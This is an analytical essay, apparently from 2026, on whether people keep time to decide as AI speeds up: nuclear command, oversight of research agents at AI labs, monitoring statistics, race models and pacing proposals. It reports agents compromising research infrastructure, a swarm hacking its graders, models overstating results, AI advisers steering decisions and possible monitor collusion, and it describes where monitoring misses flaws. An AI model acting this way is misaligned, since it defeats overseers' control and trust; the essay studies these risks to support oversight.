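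Rivals can help each other avoid false alarms too. Schelling compared them to business partners who each put a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By the same logic, a country can make itself safer by improving its enemy's warning system. In 1995 Russia's system reacted to a scientific rocket from Norway, and an aide brought President Yeltsin the case used to order a nuclear launch. Russia and the United States later planned a joint centre for sharing data on missile launches, but it never opened.

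Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement that the US and Soviet navies used to avoid misunderstandings at sea. A government could quickly tell its rival that a drone had malfunctioned, for example. The rival might not believe it, since outsiders can't see how much a system decides for itself, so the two sides would need to build some trust before a crisis.

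In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026, a US defence official said that a person would remain involved in every such decision, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*. The Biden-Xi agreement isn't binding, and Horowitz expects states that are less sure they could retaliate to be less willing to accept similar limits.

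The agreement, like the US rules on targeting, does not guarantee anyone time to think. Shanahan wants officials to disclose when they have used generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to study beforehand how errors could spread from one system to another. Leaders would then have some idea of which information to question first, even if they had only a few minutes.

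## How much human attention is left in a lab that automates its own research?

Leaders in a nuclear crisis at least know when they have a decision to make. Staff at an AI company often don't, because software agents make many of the small decisions in their research. In automated AI research, AI systems do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

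### From an idea to a release

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would get better at mathematics if it trained on more worked solutions. She decides whether the idea is worth testing, then designs an experiment, perhaps training two small models that differ only in their data. Somebody has to collect the solutions, write the code and watch the training runs for crashes or odd results. The researcher analyses the scores and tells her colleagues what she found. If the idea works, senior staff decide whether to use it in the next large model, and later whether that model is safe enough to release.

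OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's use of agents by phase of work. In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August, they wrote more code, gave much more technical help and monitored many more training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the text they produced, though choosing a project takes far fewer words than programming it.

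The agents are better at some steps than others. By November, OpenAI's agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a model after training).

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that staff added to the company's codebase in May 2026 and more than 90% by November. Claude is also very good at experiments with a fixed goal. In one recurring test, it must speed up the code that trains a small model. In April it achieved a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times.

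Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it and making the important decisions. Companies have delegated the work itself to AI more than the reviewing or the decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its computing power. It rates each kind of work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Near the top of the scale, AI "collaborates" if agents do large pieces under close direction and people combine them. AI "leads" if agents do most of a task from a broad request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results.

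Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, and did none of the measured work fully autonomously. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it. The figures therefore depend partly on Claude's judgement of its own role.

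An average can also hide projects in which people do very little. If AI leads a quarter of the tasks in every project, people still do hands-on work in all of them. If it leads every task in a quarter of the projects and none in the rest, the average is the same, but people only supervise in that quarter. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report any line of research in which AI leads every task.

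### Minutes of attention per hour of agent work

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday. By November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that these figures measure running time, including the time of agents that other agents started. They therefore do not mean that each researcher had gained five more researchers.

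The amount of agent time per researcher limits how closely people can watch. A researcher who spent a whole eight-hour day watching agents would have had 19 minutes for each hour of agent time in August, and less than 11 minutes in November. An agent can write more in an hour than anyone could read in 11 minutes, although it may spend part of that hour waiting for a program to finish.

Attention is also spread unevenly. In August, the median researcher at OpenAI used a little over $600 worth of computing a day, while the top tenth of users each used more than $7,000. If they work similar hours, the heaviest users give each dollar of computing about one-twelfth as much attention as the median researcher does.

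An October 2026 company report on employment found that Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for people. This figure measures how long the machines are idle, so it doesn't show whether people are taking their time to deliberate. The person might be reading the output carefully, but could also be in a meeting or busy with other sessions.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, offers a way to judge whether people are paying enough attention. In their definition, people oversee research to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control it, for example by finding errors in an agent's code. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets:

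**oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved**

A company's oversight capacity is how much oversight it could achieve with its monitoring tools and its staff's knowledge and time. It may not use all of it, because review costs money and slows the work. Automation can help or hurt each of these factors.

| | The gap narrows if | The gap widens if |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight needed | AI makes fewer errors than people | AI makes more errors or produces more to check, or faster progress raises the stakes of each decision |
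| Oversight capacity | Staff have more free hours, agents keep detailed logs, and AI tools help with checking | The company employs fewer researchers, results become harder to understand, or staff lose touch with the details |
| Oversight achieved | Staff use their free hours for review, and software monitors agents continuously | Staff hurry, or give agents instructions without following up |

One advantage of automation is that a company can record everything an agent does, whereas few people would accept such complete monitoring at work.

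Staff's understanding of their own work is harder to protect. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The company chose these quotations, so they do not show how common the problem is. But if many researchers feel this way, extra review time would help less than it seems to, because people would first have to work out what they were reviewing.

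Researchers may also talk to each other less. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over this work, and one team stopped holding them. This saves time for everyone involved, but researchers may get fewer questions from colleagues about why they are running an experiment.

### Where the freed hours go

When agents take over routine coding, researchers could spend the freed hours on oversight, but Chan and colleagues caution that they could instead spend them on making models more capable.

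Suppose a team works 400 hours a week, 360 of them on improving models and 40 on oversight. Its work needs 50 hours of oversight, so the team falls 10 hours short. Agents then triple the team's output and free 180 hours of research time. If the need for oversight grows in proportion to output, it rises to 150 hours.

| How the team uses the 180 hours | Hours of oversight achieved | Gap in hours |
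|---|---|---|
| All on improving models | 40 | 110 |
| A quarter on oversight | 85 | 65 |
| 100 hours on oversight | 140 | 10 |

The team has to put more than half of its freed time into oversight to keep the gap from growing. The first row is probably too optimistic, since the extra research would need oversight too. If better tools halved the human time needed to check each item, the team would need 75 hours of oversight in total, and 25 of the freed hours would be enough to hold the gap at 10.

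From Anthropic's description, AI seems to have increased output more than review. Its staff are working faster and on a wider range of problems, including some they would otherwise have left alone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes made the system more reliable, so some of the time saved went into quality. But a person who spent 15 minutes checking each fix would need 200 hours, or five working weeks.

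Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers divide their hours. The split of computing power between safety and other research is a poorer guide to how much people work on each. Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less computing power than training large models, according to IT之家, so a small share of computing power does not necessarily mean little human effort.

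### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic's monitoring software reads transcripts of what agents did and flags those that may show harmful behaviour. After further automatic filtering, people review about 50 a week. Pistillo and colleagues used the company's figures to estimate what share of the agents' activity people review. The software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts.

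| | Number per week | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that agents produce | 50–100 million | 100% |
| Transcripts that software flags | About 100,000 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Transcripts that people review | About 50 | 0.00005–0.0001% |

People therefore review one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and at most one in a million of all transcripts. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A separate system checks agents' actions before they are carried out. According to IT之家, it checked more than a billion actions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000.

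Software ranks the transcripts and people read the top 50, so the tiny share they read doesn't show how much harmful behaviour they miss. Suppose 20 of a week's 100 million transcripts show an agent doing something seriously harmful. If the software ranks all 20 in its top 50, people see every one. If it ranks only six that high, they miss the other 14. If people instead read 50 transcripts chosen at random, they would have about one chance in 100,000 of finding even one of the 20.

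The 50 transcripts are only those that reach human safety reviewers. Researchers also see results from the agents they direct, so the figure also isn't the share of AI's work that anyone looks at. But the figures show that the safety reviewers depend almost completely on software to decide what they should look at.

A lab can partly choose how many reviews its staff do. At two hours each, 50 reviews a week would occupy two and a half people, and 200 would occupy ten. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts for ten minutes each would take more than 400 people, which may not be worthwhile. If the software ranks the transcripts well, each further one would probably be less worrying than the one before.

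OpenAI's reports imply that it escalates between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' activity for review, at least ten times Anthropic's share. The companies may count and filter agents' activity differently, so the higher share doesn't mean that OpenAI is more careful.

### Finding out what reviewers miss

People could look for the software's mistakes by reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. This works well for common problems but poorly for rare ones. If they read 3,000 and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in a thousand was harmful. With 50 million transcripts a week, almost 50,000 could still be harmful.

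Pistillo and colleagues would rather plant known flaws in the agents' work and count how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. US airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-ray screens. Apollo Research, where the team works, has tested monitoring software from Anthropic and OpenAI this way, but nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step or the AI summaries that help reviewers. However, planted flaws only test for problems that somebody has already thought of.

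Reviewers also need to act in time. At Anthropic they almost always look at a transcript within a week of its creation, which is soon enough to correct a pattern of behaviour but may be too late to stop a particular action. In a case OpenAI disclosed in 2026, its software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Staff stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

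In this case, most of the delay between the behaviour and the response came from people. They may have used the time well, but the agent could keep acting while they thought. As at Knight Capital, it can be safer to stop the system first and look for the cause afterwards. Pausing one agent usually costs a company little and could give reviewers hours to deliberate. Pausing a large training run because of a false alarm would cost more.

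### When AI reviews AI

AI reviewers can greatly extend human attention because they can read everything, don't get tired, and can leave people free to study the few cases that are hard to judge. Anthropic now has Claude check proposed changes to its code for bugs and security flaws. The company estimates that if Claude had checked every earlier change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot website.

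This is good evidence that AI can find errors that skilled people miss, since Anthropic says its engineers had overlooked these bugs, but weaker evidence that Claude can find its own errors. The test looked only at bugs that had caused incidents, so it does not show how often the reviewer would have flagged harmless code. Each such false alarm takes up human time.

People already rely on tools whose work they don't inspect. Chan and colleagues compare AI to high-level programming languages, in which programmers write readable instructions and a program called a compiler translates them into machine code. Hardly anyone reads that code, yet people can build more complex software and still get roughly what they intended. But compilers rarely make mistakes and work from exact instructions, while an agent has to interpret a vague request. Its reviewer must therefore judge whether it understood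 what the person wanted.

The main objection to AI review is that the reviewer may miss the same flaws as the agent it checks, especially if both are versions of the same model. Suppose each AI reviewer misses 10% of serious flaws. If two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, only 1% of flaws get past both. If they miss the same flaws, 10% still get through, and adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help.

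Reality is probably in between. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5.3% of flaws get past two reviewers. Adding more AI reviewers could bring this close to 5%, but no lower. A person who catches even half of the flaws in the blind spot would then help more than any number of extra AI reviewers. But those flaws are hard to get in front of a person because no AI reviewer flags them. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that AI monitors might collude with the agents they oversee, in which case the monitors' mistakes would be deliberate.

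Companies can reduce the problem by using reviewers from different developers, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes. Checks that don't depend on an AI's judgement help more. In 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to settle a famous mathematical problem about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that reading everything the agents wrote would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work. Nobody had to read it all, because a computer could verify the proof and people only needed to check that it proved the right statement.

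AI research rarely has such a complete check. A program can confirm that a model's score on a safety test has risen, but somebody still has to ask whether the test measures safety.

### What people still decide

People at both companies still make the most consequential decisions. At OpenAI, they set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Agents also still need their guidance on long tasks. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours included at least one human intervention. In July 2026, after agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks while staff strengthened its safeguards.

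An Anthropic experiment shows how small the human role in research can become. The research question was whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

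People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. The people's part needed the most judgement, because the result did not carry over cleanly to the larger models that Anthropic uses in its products. An organisation that looked only at the 97% result could have trusted the method too soon.

Agents are getting better at smaller research judgements. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the AI's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had made poor choices, this does not show that Claude usually has better judgement. But the results may tempt researchers to let agents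 make more of these choices.

People can also approve a decision without really making it. Before a release, AI agents may run the safety tests, sort the results and write the summary. Senior staff who spend a week on that summary have plenty of time to deliberate, but they are considering evidence that AI selected.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study that Pistillo and colleagues cite, examined how much advisers of this kind can influence experts' research decisions. The researchers secretly assigned each AI agent an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agents changed a smaller share of decisions. Still, requiring human approval gives little protection if people usually approve what the AI recommends.

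Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they will never delegate, and to test approvers with deliberately flawed proposals. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human review for certain decisions, but has not said which ones. A list would at least keep companies from delegating those decisions out of habit, and the tests would show whether approvers were using their authority.

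Outsiders can't easily tell how much attention these decisions get. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. METR, a nonprofit, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power went to safety, but that check was dropped partway through, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

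Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators could watch how staff review an agent's work or approve a release, including how long staff spend and how often they say no.

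## Does faster AI progress leave labs and governments time to decide?

An AI company could review its agents' work carefully and still leave its rivals, its regulators and the public short of time, because faster research means they have more changes to respond to each month.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 all arrive within ten years. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis takes 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a quite different and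 much riskier course.

Speeding up events tenfold would leave people less time to deliberate, because they wouldn't think and talk ten times faster too. The paper illustrates this with a second version, in which the century takes its usual hundred years but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions would also lag behind because many work to fixed schedules, such as annual budgets and elections every few years. They also learn by trial and error, which can take decades when they have to wait to see how the first attempt turned out.

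Forethought thinks AI will probably cause a speedup of this size. If the trends of early 2025 last until AI systems' total research effort matches that of people, AI effort would then grow at least 25-fold a year, while human effort grows by less than 5%. Drug trials and large physics experiments would speed up less than mathematics or programming, so not every decision would become urgent at once.

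The paper recommends doing some of the deliberation early. Governments could start designing rules now for questions such as the rights of digital minds, and could learn to use AI advisers before they need them urgently. Better AI could help with later decisions, but some decisions will have to be made before it is available.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He notes that in four years, the length of one US presidential term, AI models went from hardly being able to program to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

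### An uneven speedup

How much time people lose depends on which activities speed up. Suppose a certain amount of progress in AI capabilities used to take 12 months. AI then makes capability research five times faster and safety research three times faster, but people still take as long to make decisions as before.

| Speed of capability research | Months per unit of progress | Safety research per unit, in months of work at the old speed | Months for human decisions per unit |
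|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI sped anything up | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Five times faster | 2.4 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Slowed to three times faster | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Slowed to the old speed | 12 | 36 | 12 |

At full speed, AI progress is five times faster than before, but safety research is only three times faster. Each unit of progress therefore gets 60% of the safety research it used to get, and people have 20% of the time they used to have for it.

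A pace of AI progress slow enough for safety researchers may still be much too fast for legislators. If companies slowed capability research to three times its old speed, safety research would catch up, but people would have only a third as much time to decide as before. Companies would have to return to the old speed to give legislators all of that time back.

The example assumes that every unit of progress needs as much thought as the last. Some improvements may need no new decisions, and others may raise several questions at once. AI could also help people prepare decisions, as it can for a president's staff. If it halved the time a legislature needed, the legislature could do in 2.4 months what used to take 4.8.

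### How fast is progress now?

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest look outsiders have had so far, although the company redacted much of the evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there for eleven weeks, ending in October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees, examined data on test scores, computing power and AI use, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

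Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. At twice the old pace, a year's worth of change takes six months, and at 1.4 times the old pace it takes about eight and a half.

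METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speedup. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's speedup may have come from a change in training methods that OpenAI had made earlier, rather than from the help of AI agents. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason step by step. AI agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's speedup was similar in size and came about a year later. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in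 late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about 2026.

OpenAI's data suggest a larger change. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses OpenAI measured for 13 models on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

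The models did not necessarily become useful seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that METR researchers suggested another reason in December why loss and capability scores might diverge. Models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which a test of predicting the next piece of text would not measure.

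The sudden fall may also owe more to human research than to AI. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together.

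Direct tests of AI as a researcher give weaker results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

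These findings are compatible with METR's, because a laboratory can speed up a great deal by giving AI well-specified work while people supply the ideas. By Amdahl's law, if ideas and judgement took 40% of research time and AI did everything else instantly, research would go 2.5 times as fast. It could go much faster only if AI also took over that 40%, and the tests by Epoch AI and Kirgis's team suggest that the models of mid-2026 could not yet do so reliably. Newer models may already be better at it.

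For now, the most reasonable estimate seems to be a speedup of 1.4 to 2 times for tasks with clear answers. That is far below the fivefold speedup in the example, but a legislature would still have only 50 to 70% of its former time per unit of progress. Forecasts have also been too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

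### Two models of a race

Companies could choose to develop AI more slowly. Economists and philosophers have used game theory to work out when they would.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI is safe. If the winner chooses a care level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

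Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which the model calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy for a rival to build a safe AI as to build one itself. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, and that skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and m. More care makes a victory safer but less likely, and the best compromise for each team is:

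**care = m ÷ (number of teams × enmity)**

up to a maximum of 1. If m and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team raises it to 67%. If enmity between the original two fell to 0.5, both would take full care.

The result changes if two teams can see each other's skill. The leader then takes just enough care that the other team would not want to overtake it by being more reckless:

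**care = lead ÷ enmity**

again up to 1. Close races are therefore the most dangerous. With an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.1 accepts a 90% chance of disaster. When m is 1, the lead between two randomly chosen teams averages one-third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when the teams know nothing. In this model, information makes the race more dangerous.

Armstrong's teams each make one choice and cannot change it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research advances at a constant speed, slower than a racing firm. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A pause does not remove the risk immediately, because safety research still has to catch up with the leading firm's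 existing AI.

In the simplest version, the risk is the same however far ahead the firm is. Both firms then do better by advancing only as fast as safety research if:

**yearly risk of disaster > (1 − relative speed of safety research) × yearly profit growth when both race**

Suppose safety research advances at 60% of the speed of a racing firm, as in the earlier example, and both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year if they raced. Both firms gain from slowing to the pace of safety research if the yearly risk is above about 8%. If safety research advanced at 80% of racing speed, the threshold would be about 4%, because the firms would give up less growth by slowing down.

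Firms may still race when both would gain from restraint. At intermediate risk, the model has two possible outcomes. If each firm expects the other to hold back, both do, but if each expects a race, neither gains by slowing down alone. A credible public agreement might therefore help even without penalties, by changing what the firms expect. The firms always race when risk is low, but when it is high, continuous racing is no longer stable because a firm would rather slow down even if its rival kept going.

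The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so restraint would be easier if they also counted the harm to everyone else. But the model's firms know how large the risk is, while real companies disagree about it. A firm that puts the yearly risk at 1% would race in situations where a firm that puts it at 20% would stop. Firms in this model can also restart after a pause. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's other model, a firm that stops cannot restart, even if it stopped by mistake.

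The two models have opposite implications for whether firms should be able to see each other's progress. In Armstrong's model, a team that sees a close rival takes less care, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms find restraint easier to sustain when they can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic for most of the race, because AI companies release new systems several times a year and can change course between releases. Armstrong's might fit better near the end, if companies believed that one more breakthrough would decide the race.

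### Time to test a model

A company has its clearest chance to reconsider just before it releases a model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine its new models. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

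Shorter testing could be just as good if testers work faster. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that testers would take 60 days to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each day. Then:

**chance of finding the flaw = 1 − exp(−days of testing ÷ 60)**

| Days of testing | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance if AI makes testing five times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11% | 44% |
| 30 | 39% | 92% |
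| 180 | 95% | Almost 100% |

With the faster tools, 30 days of testing are almost as good as 180 days were before, but a week is still much worse. The company also has to decide what to do if testers find a flaw, and if they find it on the last day, the company must either postpone the release or accept the risk.

Since June 2026 the US government has had a role in this period. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In practice, companies may have less choice than "voluntary" implies. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing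 System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as de facto licensing.

If the framework applied equally to every leading company, it could work like a trading pause, because no company would fall behind by waiting. But "up to 30 days" could mean only three days. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how long officials spend testing or what would make them object.

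A waiting period before release also comes too late for some decisions, because companies use their best models internally first. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. At twice the old pace, those 16 weeks contained as much progress as 32 weeks used to.

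### Proposals to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

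His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

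Amodei believes that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose those capabilities are two years away at the old pace. At twice that pace they are one year away, so returning to the old pace would gain a year. If AI research sped up to five times the old pace, they would be less than five months away, and returning would gain about 19 months. An agreement to return to the old pace therefore gains more time when progress is faster, but companies also have to give up more.

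More time helps only if people can use it. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when some people first proposed one, because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models sometimes misbehave in ways researchers can study. He also wants to use the time for public debate, which may need a slower pace than safety research.

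Other industry leaders, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and SpaceX's Elon Musk, soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on tools for pacing. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself entirely without people. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

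Altman and Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's approach on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, and they want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has not said where the first limit would be or how a company would pass the check. In a comment on Altman and Brockman's piece, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

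The criticism is fair as long as the numbers are missing, but the design has an advantage over a fixed waiting period. If safeguards take two years to develop, a 30-day delay ends far too soon, while a limit of this kind would hold for the full two years. Companies would also race to pass the check, because the first to pass could move ahead. That would reward good safety research but also tempt companies to present weak evidence as proof.

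OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as one measure for setting the limits. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki published the company's own figures even though they would help competitors see where it stood. A company can measure perplexity before the later stages of training and use it to forecast how strong the finished model will be, so people could start deliberating earlier.

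Four days after OpenAI's statement, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But he points out that perplexity does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems. The comparison of GPT-4o and o3 supports his point, since a limit on perplexity would have treated the two models the same.

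Lorica also describes Anthropic's concern that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. When the limit rose, they could use all the improvements at once, much as OpenAI may have done with its two years of stored-up research. Governments would have had longer to prepare, but they would then face a sudden jump and have to make many decisions together. Raising the limit in smaller, more frequent steps would reduce the jump, as would limits on several measures instead of one.

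### Verification, outsiders and delay

Companies will wait for each other only if they can tell that the others are waiting too. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between companies because it depends on the test text, and OpenAI measured its models on private code. The companies would need a shared test that nobody could see in advance. They would also need to know about models that a rival had trained but not released.

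Embedded evaluators could see such models, but Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that evaluators may not be free to say what they find. People who want a slower race can reasonably want research secrets kept from rivals, and an evaluator could protect those secrets by telling rivals only whether a company had kept to the limit. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should demand the full METR report.

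In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Amodei's company was leading the race when it called for a slowdown, and was preparing to go public. Other critics worry that government rules would mainly protect established companies. Which companies benefit depends partly on the rule. Expensive audits burden small firms more, whereas a limit on capability stops the leader first and gives the others time to catch up. A government could set either kind of rule and check compliance itself, without leaving the choice to any company.

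Companies that agree to slow down can't gain more time than their lead over companies outside the agreement, unless they are willing to fall behind. Suppose the members are eight months ahead of an outsider and slow to half speed while the outsider carries on as before. The outsider catches up after 16 months, during which the members make eight months' worth of progress, so they gain eight months. If they stop completely, the outsider catches up after eight months and the gain is the same.

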